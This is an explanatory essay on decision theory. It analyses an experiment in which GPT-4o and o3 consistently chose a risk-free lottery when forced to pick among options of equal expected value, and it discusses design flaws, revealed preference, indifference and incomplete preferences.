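# Variance aversion in language models forced to choose among risky options

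## Lotteries, variance and attitudes to risk

In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) offered two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and o3, three options with the same average payoff. Both models nearly always said they were indifferent when they were allowed to, but when they had to choose one option, both took the risk-free one every time. Payne described the second result as an aversion to variance, which measures how far an option's possible outcomes spread around their average. Whether that description fits depends on what counts as an attitude to risk and on what it means for a language model to choose.

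### Three lotteries with one expected value

Decision theorists describe a risky option as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) is a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, one with a single outcome of probability 1, which puts guaranteed payments and bets on the same footing. Payne's options were three lotteries over points:

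- the sure thing, which pays 0.5 for certain;
- the coin flip, which pays 1 with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing;
- the long shot, which pays 2 with a 25% chance and otherwise nothing.

The expected value of a lottery is its average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability. It is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the sure thing, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the coin flip, and 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5 for the long shot. Neither gamble gives 0.5 in any single round, but each would average about 0.5 over a great many rounds.

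The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, weighted by their probabilities. The sure thing has a variance of 0, since its only outcome is its average. Both outcomes of the coin flip lie 0.5 away from the average, so its variance is 0.5² = 0.25. In the long shot, the prize lies 1.5 above the average and the blank 0.5 below it, so the variance is 0.25 × 2.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Payne's appendix mistakenly gives 0.375 for the long shot, but this doesn't change the order of the options. Squaring gives distant outcomes more weight, so the long shot's prize accounts for three quarters of the variance although it has only a one in four chance of occurring.

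Variance is a crude measure of risk in general, because two lotteries can have the same variance while only one of them carries a small chance of disaster. It is adequate for comparing these three options, since each can be made by adding risk to the one before. Replacing the sure thing's 0.5 with a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 gives the coin flip, and replacing the coin flip's prize of 1 with a fair toss between 0 and 2 gives the long shot. Economists call this kind of change a mean-preserving spread, because it spreads out the outcomes without changing their average. Anyone who dislikes such spreads ranks the sure thing first and the long shot last, however they measure risk.

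The chance of ending up with nothing rises along with the variance, however, from 0 to 50% to 75%. The sure thing is also the only option without uncertainty, and people give extra weight to certainty (psychologists call this the certainty effect). Choosing the sure thing could therefore reflect a concern for variance, for the chance of getting nothing, or for certainty.

### Neutral, averse and seeking

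A risk-neutral chooser ranks lotteries by expected value alone, so it has no reason to prefer one of Payne's options to another. A risk-averse chooser is willing to give up some expected value for a less spread-out lottery, while a risk-seeking chooser will give up expected value for a more spread-out one.

Researchers usually measure these attitudes by finding a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser considers equally good. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 units of a game currency and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 units. The gamble has an expected value of 10, so a risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble when the sure amount is below 10 and takes the sure amount when it is above 10. A chooser who switches to the sure amount at 7 gives up 3 units of expected value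 for safety. The same attitude can be expressed as a risk premium, the extra expected value that a risky option must offer before the chooser takes it over a safe one.

Payne's three options cannot yield a measurement of this sort, because choosing the sure thing gives up no expected value. Choices among them can show variance aversion, a weaker notion that means choosing the lower-variance lottery when expected values are equal, whether or not the chooser would give up any expected value to do so. A chooser who took the sure 0.5 over the coin flip, but switched to the coin flip as soon as the sure amount dropped to 0.49, would be variance averse with almost no risk aversion.

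### Concave utility

The oldest explanation of risk aversion grew out of the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In Gabriel Cramer's simplified version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then pays the player 1 unit of money if heads came on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each ending adds half a unit to the expected value (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play.

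Cramer answered in a letter of 1728 that people value money by the use they can make of it. He suggested that this value might, for example, grow with the square root of the amount, which would make the game worth about 2.9 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits him with the first clear statement of decreasing marginal utility, the idea that each further unit of money adds less value than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar proposal in 1738 that used a logarithm instead of the square root.

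In modern terms, a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the chooser values it. Expected utility theory holds that a rational chooser maximises the average of those numbers. The function is concave when each added unit brings less utility than the last. Applying Cramér's square root to Payne's options gives the following.

| Option | Expected value | Variance | Expected utility (square root) | Certainty equivalent |
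|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing: 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0 | √0.5 ≈ 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip: 50% chance of 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × √1 = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Long shot: 25% chance of 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.354 | 0.125 |

The chooser prefers the sure 0.5 because the first half point adds 0.707 units of utility, while the second adds only 0.293. Switching to the coin flip means an even chance of losing 0.707 units and an even chance of gaining 0.293. For this chooser to accept the coin flip instead, its prize would have to rise from 1 to 2, which doubles its expected value to 1 and makes the risk premium 0.5.

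Every strictly concave utility function ranks the three options in the same order, because each option is a mean-preserving spread of the one before. A linear function gives all three the same expected utility. A convex function, one that bends upwards, reverses the order. For example, if utility is the square of the payoff, the expected utilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

The choice does not depend on how strongly the function bends. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, score each option as its expected value minus β times its average squared outcome, where β is positive for a risk-averse chooser, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Payne's options have average squared outcomes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so their scores are 0.5 − 0.25β, 0.5 − 0.5β and 0.5 − β. The sure option scores highest whether β is 0.0001 or 1. Choices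 among options with equal expected values can therefore show the direction of an attitude to risk but not its strength.

Two people can make the same safe choice for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum and would only risk losing it for a very large potential gain. Expected utility theory represents both preferences with a concave function, although only the drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup values it less than the first. Several rival theories therefore treat sensitivity to risk as separate from the value of the outcomes.

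### How a language model chooses

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and software draws one token at random according to them. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats. When researchers report that a model "chose" an option, they mean that the text it produced named that option.

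With u for a token's score and τ for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that only the labels A and B have any real chance, and that A's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At 0.2 the share rises above 99%, and at 5 it falls to about 55%. As the temperature approaches zero the top-scoring token always wins, however narrow its lead.

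Because of this randomness, a single answer is weak evidence, so researchers give a model the same prompt many times and count the answers. Mikaelson and colleagues presented each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly for models whose internal numbers are public, but for most of the commercial models they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

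Fifty repetitions with one model are fifty draws from a single probability distribution, so they are more like one person answering fifty times than fifty people answering once. A model that picked another option 6% of the time would still give fifty identical answers in about one series out of twenty, so identical answers don't prove that a model always makes the same choice. Because a low temperature magnifies small differences in score, a choice frequency of 100% can come from a slight preference as well as a strong one.

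### Reasoning models and heuristics

GPT-4o starts answering immediately, although it will write out intermediate steps if the prompt calls for them. o3 is a reasoning model, trained to generate working before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, such models use these "reasoning tokens" to break down the prompt and consider several approaches.

A choice frequency measures something different when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing. Buchanan and Foster made their models answer with a single token, and they liken the result to the fast, associative judgments that psychologists contrast with step-by-step thought. In a longer answer, each token depends on the text before it. Once a model has written that the risk-free option is the natural one to take, it is almost certain to choose that option, and most of the randomness comes from the reasoning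 before that point. A high choice frequency then means that the model's reasoning usually leads to the same option.

Experimenters have also lost some control over these settings. Reasoning models, including those of o3's generation, generally do not let users set the temperature, according to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting. Researchers also cannot always turn reasoning off for comparison. Mikaelson and colleagues dropped the no-reasoning condition from their tests of the newest models because several did not allow it, and OpenAI offers no way to turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra.

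Payne calls the models' preference for the risk-free option a "heuristic", meaning a simple rule used in place of a full calculation, such as "take whatever is guaranteed". Applying this rule to the three options only requires finding the one with a probability of 100%. Such rules save effort and often serve well, though this one would also favour a sure 0.5 over a 99% chance of 100. The term does not quite fit what o3 did. In the reasoning that Payne reproduces, the model first calculated all three expected values and found them equal, and only then turned to the risk-free option.

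## The experiment that removed the option of indifference

Payne's forced choice was the last in a series of experiments on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky decisions. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often their present position. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. Payne wanted to know whether language models do the same. He first presented his three lotteries in stories and later as symbols, and the models' choices differed sharply between the two.

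### The lotteries as stories

In one story the model plays the head coach in a championship game with two minutes left. It can control the tempo (the sure thing), mount a balanced attack (the coin flip) or launch a "blitz" (the long shot). In the gain version the score is tied, and each play may earn the team an advantage. In the loss version the team trails by 15 points, and each play may keep the opponent from extending its lead. Payne wrote two more civilian stories, about a merger and a change of career, and four about disputes between states. He gave the stories to GPT-4o, o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 4, one of which reasons before it answers.

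When the score was level, the models chose to control the tempo 88.8% of the time. When the team was trailing, they chose the blitz 85.6% of the time. In both versions, every play had an expected value of 0.5 points, and the story listed no neutral option. So models that have to pick one of these lotteries do not always pick the safest.

In one answer GPT-4o defended the blitz by arguing that a cautious play was "unlikely to alter the outcome in our favor". A human coach might well agree, since the aim is to win rather than to raise the average score, and variance helps a team that is far behind. (Payne's numbers don't quite fit the story, since even 2 points would not close a gap of 15.) The story is therefore an imperfect test of framing. Kahneman and Tversky's best-known framing problem describes a single situation in two ways, whereas a level game and a 15-point deficit are different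 situations that a coach could reasonably treat differently.

The direction of the effect also depended on the story. In the career story, the models took more risk in the gain version than in the loss version, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. In the three English-language disputes between states, the models chose the long shot, which meant escalating the conflict, only once in more than 700 valid answers.

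The models also differed in whether they recognized, in their written explanations, that the lotteries were equal on average. GPT-4o rarely calculated expected values in the stories, so most of its choices there were not attempts to break a known tie. o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time in the military stories, but it did not always break the tie the same way. In one answer it found the three values identical, weighed "downside risk vs. strategic signalling" and chose to match the other side's forces (the coin flip). In another it made the same calculation, wrote that "risk becomes the decisive variable" and chose to negotiate (the sure thing).

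### The lotteries as symbols

Payne suspected that the models' attitudes to risk came from the language of the stories, so he replaced the stories with formal notation. His prompt, headed "Reference point problem", contained these elements:

- a starting state s₀ and a reference value R = 0;
- a rule for the change that an outcome ω brings, Δ(ω) = ω − s₀;
- a rule for the value of that change, V(Δ) = Δ;
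- three actions, A₁, A₂ and A₃, which are the sure thing, the coin flip and the long shot with their payoffs written as values of Δ (A₁, for example, gives Δ = +0.5 with probability 1);
- the task, to find a* = arg sup E[V(Δ(a))], meaning the action with the highest expected value of V.

The rule V(Δ) = Δ makes the value of a change equal to its size, so a change of 2 is worth four times a change of 0.5. Because this utility function is linear, the rule makes the chooser risk-neutral. o3 drew this conclusion itself when it worked through the problem.

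The two conditions differed only in their closing instruction. In the free-choice condition, Payne asked for a complete mathematical analysis and the optimal action, and added, "If multiple actions are optimal, you are free to declare indifference." In the forced-choice condition, he asked for "the single optimal action" and ended with, "If multiple actions are optimal, you must choose one."

He gave these prompts only to GPT-4o and o3. Each model answered 200 times under each instruction, 100 times in a gain version that started at the reference value (s₀ = 0) and 100 times in a loss version that started below it.

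| Model | Version | Free choice: declared indifference | Forced choice: took the sure thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gain | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | Loss | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| o3 | Gain | 100 of 100 | 99 of 99 |
| o3 | Loss | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-4o declared indifference in 196 of 200 free choices, with all four exceptions in the gain version, and o3 did so in all 200. Payne's text rounds this up to 100% for both models. In the forced condition, GPT-4o took the sure thing all 200 times, and o3 took it in all 199 of its valid answers, with one answer discarded.

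Each row of the table combines two sets of 50 runs, which Payne labels scenarios α and β. The printed template does not make clear how they differ. Its only blank is the starting state, which the gain versions set to 0. The results for α and β are almost the same.

### o3's tie-break and Payne's interpretation

Payne reproduces one of o3's forced-choice answers. After finding the three expected values equal, the model began a step titled "Choose one maximiser (tie-breaking)", where it noted that the problem required a single choice and wrote, "A natural tie-breaker is to select the risk-free option."

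Payne had expected that forcing a choice might bring back the framing effects of the stories, and he found it remarkable that both models instead settled on certainty whatever the starting point. He describes this aversion to variance as "smuggled in by the models themselves", arguing that nobody had told them freedom from risk was desirable and that they could just as well have chosen the chance of a larger gain. He concludes that the preference seems inherent in their most rational mode of reasoning.

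As he says, the prompt contains no reason to prefer the sure thing, but it contains no reason to prefer either gamble either. Since the model had to answer, whatever decided its choice had to come from outside the prompt. If o3 had chosen the long shot because it offered the biggest prize, o3 would have been adding that rule just as much. The notable result is that two models gave the same answer every time.

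There is less evidence for the models' reasons than for their choices. Payne offers the o3 answer as a good example but doesn't report how many of the other 198 gave the same justification. He also prints no forced-choice reasoning from GPT-4o. For the stories, he had two language models classify the written explanations to count how many calculated expected values. A similar count of the tie-breaking rules would have shown whether GPT-4o also appealed to risk.

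### Problems with the design

The most obvious weakness is the order of the options. Payne always listed the sure thing first and labelled it A₁, followed by the coin flip and the long shot. The table would look the same whether a model chose the first option, the one with the lowest number, the one with the lowest variance or the only certain one. Choosing the first option would not be strange, since taking the first of several equal maxima is a common convention in programming.

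The order of the options does not alone explain the story results, where the safe play was also listed first, yet the trailing coach usually chose the last play listed. Order could matter more once a model has judged the options equally good. This is a greater concern for GPT-4o than for o3, because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that option order strongly influences conversational models but hardly affects reasoning models. o3 also cited risk, not position, in the answer that Payne prints.

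A second limitation is that the rule V(Δ) = Δ makes the chooser risk-neutral, so all three actions were correct answers. Taking the sure thing therefore did not contradict the indifference that the models had declared in the free condition. Before picking an action, o3 said that every action was optimal. The forced choices show only which of three correct answers the models give.

The same rule prevented the loss version from testing framing. In one of the loss problems that Payne reproduces, the starting state is −3. The sure thing leads to −2.5, the coin flip to −3 or −2, and the long shot to −3 or −1. All these outcomes are below the reference value of 0, but none is below the starting state, so the worst outcome is no change.

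Prospect theory would predict gambling here if the chooser measured the end points against 0. Suppose, for example, that a loss hurts in proportion to the square root of its size. The expected values are then about −1.58 for the sure thing, −1.57 for the coin flip and −1.55 for the long shot, so the long shot is the least bad. Payne's prompt rules out this calculation because it defines value by the change from the starting state, and the reference value R isn't in the formulas. The gain and loss versions are therefore the same arithmetic problem, and a model that follows the definitions has to treat them alike.

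This weakens Payne's broader conclusion that the biases in the stories were tied to language and disappeared when it was removed. When he replaced the stories with symbols, he removed the narrative, but he also told the models how to value outcomes, asked for a full calculation and, in the first condition, permitted indifference. Any of these changes might have removed the framing effect. Testing a story that included the rule V(Δ) = Δ, or a symbolic problem that did not specify the value function, would help to show which one did.

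The misprinted variance in Payne's appendix is less serious. The prompt gave no variances, so the misprint could not have affected the models' answers.

### Consistency and strength

The unanimous answers in the forced condition rule out random tie-breaking. If the models had chosen at random, each action would have come up about a third of the time, and 200 identical answers would have been practically impossible. The counts are consistent with the models gambling in at most about 1.5% of answers.

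The counts are much weaker evidence of how strongly the models favoured the sure thing. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice from a fixed list together with a probability for each option. They asked it to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a risky one with the same expected value. When they described the outcomes as losses and listed the guaranteed option first, Jev chose it in all 250 responses. Yet its average confidence across the two loss-worded conditions was only 16% to 25%, on a scale where 0 means an even split. With two options, that means it gave its chosen option a probability of roughly 58% to 63%. Jev always returns the more probable option, so a modest lead was enough to produce the same choice every time.

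GPT-4o and o3 generate text and do not report such probabilities, so Jev's figures can't be applied to them. Payne's counts are also limited to two models from one company. Payne tested Claude and Gemini on the stories but not on the symbolic problem, which models from 2026 may handle differently.

### Tests with the options shuffled

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's symbolic prompt with the options reordered or with newer models. Several experiments use other problems but are similar enough to be relevant to the question of order.

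*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports the closest such experiment on GPT-4o. Its scenarios were emergencies that put 600 people, $600,000, 600 hectares or 600 pieces of equipment at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. In half of the scenarios the gamble had a 1-in-3 chance of success, which made the expected values equal. The other half gave only a range for the chance, 10% to 50%. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the experimenters randomized whether the safe option was A or B.

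When the wording described what would be saved and gave no further information, GPT-4o took the safe option in all 120 runs. The other five models took it 83% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o can therefore favour a safe option consistently even when that option isn't always listed first, which makes it less likely that Payne's result came purely from a rule of picking the first option.

The same experiment also casts doubt on how far that result extends, because it suggests that GPT-4o's preference for certainty depends on the problem describing gains. When Chandramouli and Gernand described the same outcomes as losses, such as 400 people dying for certain instead of 200 being saved, GPT-4o's share of safe choices fell to 59%. Payne's loss version had no such effect, but it phrased every option as a change of zero or more. The comparison with Payne is inexact because Chandramouli and Gernand required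 an immediate answer, while Payne asked for a full analysis.

*Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, an undated poster by Chen, Domingo and Hayes, supports the same conclusion using plain sums of money. They built 380 choices between a safe and a risky option of equal expected value, with safe amounts from −$10 to +$10. They ran each choice 50 times, randomising the order of the options and their labels, F and J. GPT-4o was highly risk-averse for gains under two of the three prompt wordings, chose the risky option more often for losses, and showed little preference for either letter. The older GPT-3.5 leaned towards J under all three wordings, which shows that a model can favour a label regardless of the option it stands for.

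Jev also kept choosing the certain option when the order of the options changed. Imperatrice and colleagues used a well-known framing problem and a rewritten version, each with both wordings and both orders, and Jev chose the certain option in 1,985 of 2,000 responses. All 15 exceptions came from the original problem in its loss wording, with the risky option listed first. Order made a small difference only in that condition, where Jev's probabilities were already close to even.

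## Indifference, indecision and what a forced choice reveals

Shuffling the options can show that a chooser takes the safe one wherever it appears in the list, but not that the chooser prefers it. Someone who judges two options equally good, or who cannot rank them at all, still has to take one when told to. Payne's 399 forced choices of the sure thing are therefore weaker evidence of a preference than they seem. They look overwhelming by the method economists usually use, called revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices.

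### From choices to preferences

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The chooser could have taken either option.
2. It took the same option every time.
3. A chooser takes an option only if it ranks that option at least as high as the other.
4. A chooser that ranked the two equally would sometimes take the other one.
5. Therefore the chooser prefers the option it took.

An experimenter can check premises 1 and 2 against the record. Together with premise 3, they imply only that the chosen option ranks at least as high as the other, so the two may be tied. Premise 4 is meant to rule out a tie, but it is false of anyone who breaks ties by a fixed rule.

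Premise 3 also assumes that the chooser has a ranking. Economists call preferences complete when they rank every pair of options (a tie counts as a ranking) and incomplete when they leave some pairs unranked. In *Dissertation Abstract*, the summary of a thesis on indecisiveness, Danan (2005) points out that an undecided person forced to choose between x and y will still pick one, and that someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice. A single forced choice therefore cannot reveal indecision.

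The formal theory avoids part of this problem by working with the set of all options a chooser would be content to take from a menu. A strict preference for x over y then requires a menu from which the chooser would be content to take x but not y. Forced-choice experiments observe only one option from that set, so a chooser content with either lottery can make the same recorded choices as a chooser who would accept only the sure one.

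Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, let 282 people select several gift-card bundles from each menu to try to observe every bundle they would choose. If they had been told to name only one, any tie among those bundles would have looked like a preference.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in their 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing*, distinguished choosing, which is selecting for reasons, from picking, which is selecting when strictly indifferent between the alternatives. Their example of picking is a shopper taking one can from a row of Campbell's soup. Wanting soup gives her a reason to take a can, but that reason applies equally to every can and cannot explain why she took the one she did.

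She would still rather have any can than none, so she picks one without waiting for a reason to prefer it. An instruction to choose one of several equally good lotteries creates the same situation, because any answer satisfies the instruction and declining to answer does not.

Picking need not be random. If the shopper always takes the can at the front left, then after a hundred visits her choices look the same as those of someone who strongly prefers cans in that position. The shop could tell the two apart by taking a penny off another can, which would give a shopper who was only picking a reason to switch.

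The position of a can is an arbitrary way to settle a tie, but people often care about avoiding risk. A chooser that settles every tie in favour of the lower-variance lottery may therefore have a preference that ranks lotteries by expected value first and variance second, rather than a tie-breaking rule. Both descriptions predict the same choice from every menu, and under both, the smallest gain in expected value outweighs any amount of variance. Allowing a neutral answer can distinguish them, because a chooser that ranked the safer lottery higher would have no reason to call the two equally good.

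### Indifference and incomparability

The penny off the soup can is a version of what philosophers call the small-improvement test. Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to identify options that have no ranking. In Ruth Chang's example, from *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), a person compares a cup of coffee with a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea is better than the original, yet the person may still not find it better than the coffee.

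That response is impossible if the original cups were exactly equal. If the tea is as good as the coffee, and the fragrant tea is better than the original tea, then the fragrant tea must be better than the coffee. Someone who denies this, and also denies that either original cup was better, must think the coffee and the tea are related in some other way. Raz called such options incommensurable. Chang argues that they can be compared and are "on a par", while John Broome has suggested that it is vague which one is better. A less interesting possibility is that the person has a preference but hasn't worked out what it is. On all these accounts, the options are not equally good.

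Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness without anyone having to report a judgement. Listing the drinks each chooser would accept illustrates the idea.

| Menu | Indifferent between coffee and tea | Unable to rank coffee and tea |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | Either | Either |
| Coffee, fragrant tea | Fragrant tea only | Either |
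| Coffee, tea, fragrant tea | Fragrant tea only | Coffee or fragrant tea |

The undecided chooser's answers violate a standard condition of rational choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a chooser who accepts both coffee and plain tea from one menu must accept both or neither from any other menu that offers them. On the three-drink menu, the undecided chooser accepts the coffee but rejects the plain tea. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one, under which a chooser may reject an option only if some option they accept is better. The fragrant tea is better than the plain tea, and neither tea is better than the coffee, so the weaker axiom allows this pattern, which then counts as evidence of indecision instead of a mistake.

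The method requires knowing every option the chooser would accept, and a fixed rule for choosing when in doubt can hide some of them. If the undecided person's rule is to take coffee, they will choose it from all three menus, which looks like a preference for coffee strong enough to withstand a small improvement in the tea. With lotteries, an undecided chooser who always plays safe would look risk averse, because they would take the gamble only once it had improved by some margin. An indifferent chooser with the same habit would switch to the gamble at the first small improvement.

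### Giving people the right not to choose

When people can put off a decision, they are more likely to do so if the options are close in attractiveness (Dhar, 1997). In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that a no-choice option weakens the compromise effect, which is the tendency to take the middle option of three. Some people who are unsure what they want seem to take the middle option when they cannot decline to choose. The coin flip is the middle option in Payne's set, and the models never took it in the forced condition, so they were not compromising in this sense.

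A no-choice option may also change how people decide even if they never use it. *Rejectable Choice Sets*, a paper on consumer decisions, argues that when people can reject every option, they ask which options are acceptable as well as which is best. They then judge each option more as a whole and compare options less by individual attributes. Removing a neutral option from an experiment may therefore change the reasoning behind the answers as well as the answers allowed.

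Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested for indecision with lotteries. Their subjects compared a sure gain with a lottery between two equally likely gains. They could commit to one immediately and earn a small bonus, or keep both open until a second session a week later. Someone who prefers one option should commit to it and take the bonus. Someone who is indifferent should also commit, since either option with the bonus is better than either without it. Only a person who gains from waiting should turn the bonus down, and enough subjects did so for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

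The bonus makes this a laboratory version of the small-improvement test. The conclusion depends on Danan's stated assumption that people are undecided exactly when they strictly prefer to postpone. But someone with a clear preference today might also wait, for instance because she expects to know more in a week about her need for cash.

The most direct comparison of forced and free choice is *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022). In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, students saw all 26 menus of two or more items that can be made from five headsets of similar price. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the software drew one menu for each student, who then had to make a final choice from it. One student in four received the chosen headset. In the first experiment,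 those winners paid £1 if they had deferred on that menu, or £4 if they had changed their minds. In the second, the fees were 50p and £6.

About 35% of the students who were allowed to defer did so at least once, and those students deferred on nearly half of the menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then checked whether each student's remaining choices were consistent, with no reversals such as choosing headset A over B from one menu and B over A from another. They also gave the students a questionnaire about how hard they find making decisions.

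| Share of students with fully consistent choices | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Being allowed to defer made a large difference to indecisive students and almost none to decisive ones. This fits the idea that undecided people who have to answer will answer differently at different times. Among students who deferred at least once, a model with incomplete preferences described the whole pattern of choices and deferrals better than one with complete preferences in 81% of cases.

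The 14-percentage-point gap between the groups overstates the effect, because students who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. That share was practically zero for the forced group and almost 10% for the free group, so the corrected scores were 57% and 61%. They ran another experiment at the University of Alicante, using pairs of lotteries instead of headsets. The students who deferred in that experiment were more consistent than the others, but the forced and free groups as a whole did not differ significantly.

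People forced to choose a headset while undecided therefore tend to choose inconsistently. The models' forced choices were perfectly uniform, so if the models were undecided, they must also have followed a rule that produced the same choice every time.

### People who randomise on purpose

Premise 4 of the revealed-preference argument treats varied answers as a sign of a tie, but Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that people's answers often vary for another reason. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between two lotteries in each of ten pairs. Each lottery had up to four outcomes. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, while in four "hard" pairs each lottery had its own appeal. The students saw each pair several times, mixed in with the others. Later they saw each of seven pairs three times in a row, after being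 told that the pairs would repeat. The students were paid for one decision drawn at random from these two parts of the experiment.

At least once, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question when the repetitions were spread out, and 71% did when the repetitions came in a row, almost always on the hard pairs. Forgetting can hardly explain the changes between repetitions in a row, and neither can rethinking, since the median student spent 7 seconds on a hard pair the first time and 2 seconds on each repetition.

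Indifference also explains little of the switching. In one hard pair, students chose between a lottery with equal chances of 13, 30, 51 and 81 tokens and one with equal chances of 19, 32, 38 and 86 tokens. Both have an expected value of 43.75 tokens, and 38% of the students varied their answers when asked this question three times in a row. On another pair, where the expected values differed by 7.25 tokens, 48% did. In a questionnaire afterwards, two coders agreed on how to classify the answers of 52 students who had switched within a row. Of these, 41 said they had switched deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify, and only one cited indifference.

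On one of the spread-out repetitions, the students could also pay a token worth five cents to have a computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% of them did so at least once. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because she values both lotteries equally and would lose the fee. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students wanted to randomise.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) found the same tendency with sure amounts in *Ranges of Randomization*. Subjects faced a list of questions in which one option stayed fixed while the other changed from row to row, such as an even chance of $20 or nothing against a sure sum. In each row they could choose one option or randomise between the two. Most subjects randomised in most questions, and over wide ranges of values. Indifference cannot explain a wide range, because someone who prefers more money to less can be indifferent between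 a given gamble and at most one sure sum.

Economists disagree about why people deliberately randomise their choices. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, attribute it to a combination of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the competing explanations and attributes most mixing between options to stochastic choice, meaning choice with a random element, and only a small part to incomplete preferences.

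Varied answers are therefore poor evidence of indifference in people, just as uniform answers are poor evidence of a preference. The comparison with language models is limited because the students knew they would see the same question three times and could hedge by varying their answers. Separate runs of a model normally start without any record of one another, so the model can't hedge across them.

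### Why a forced choice might favour certainty

So far, nothing explains why a chooser under pressure should take the safe option in particular. A theory by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, offers a reason. They imagine a person who is unsure how to value a lottery and so has a set of possible utility functions instead of one. Each function v gives the lottery p a certainty equivalent, c(p, v), the sure amount with the same utility. The person values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts:

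V(p) = min c(p, v), taken over every function v in the set.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. A person might think this gamble is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500 but be unable to give an exact figure. When asked what she would pay for it, she is cautious and offers no more than $3,500. A sure $3,500 is worth $3,500 under every utility function, so caution about how to value things lowers the value she puts on gambles but not on certain outcomes.

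Suppose a chooser has two utility functions, x and √x, and must take either a certain 0.5 or a gamble with a 50% chance of 1.5 and a 50% chance of nothing. Under x, the gamble is worth its expected value, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Under √x, its expected utility is 0.5 × √1.5 ≈ 0.612, so the gamble is worth a certain 0.612² ≈ 0.375.

| Option | Worth under x | Worth under √x | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
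| 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% chance of 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The cautious chooser compares 0.5 with 0.375 and takes the certain 0.5, although the gamble has the higher expected value.

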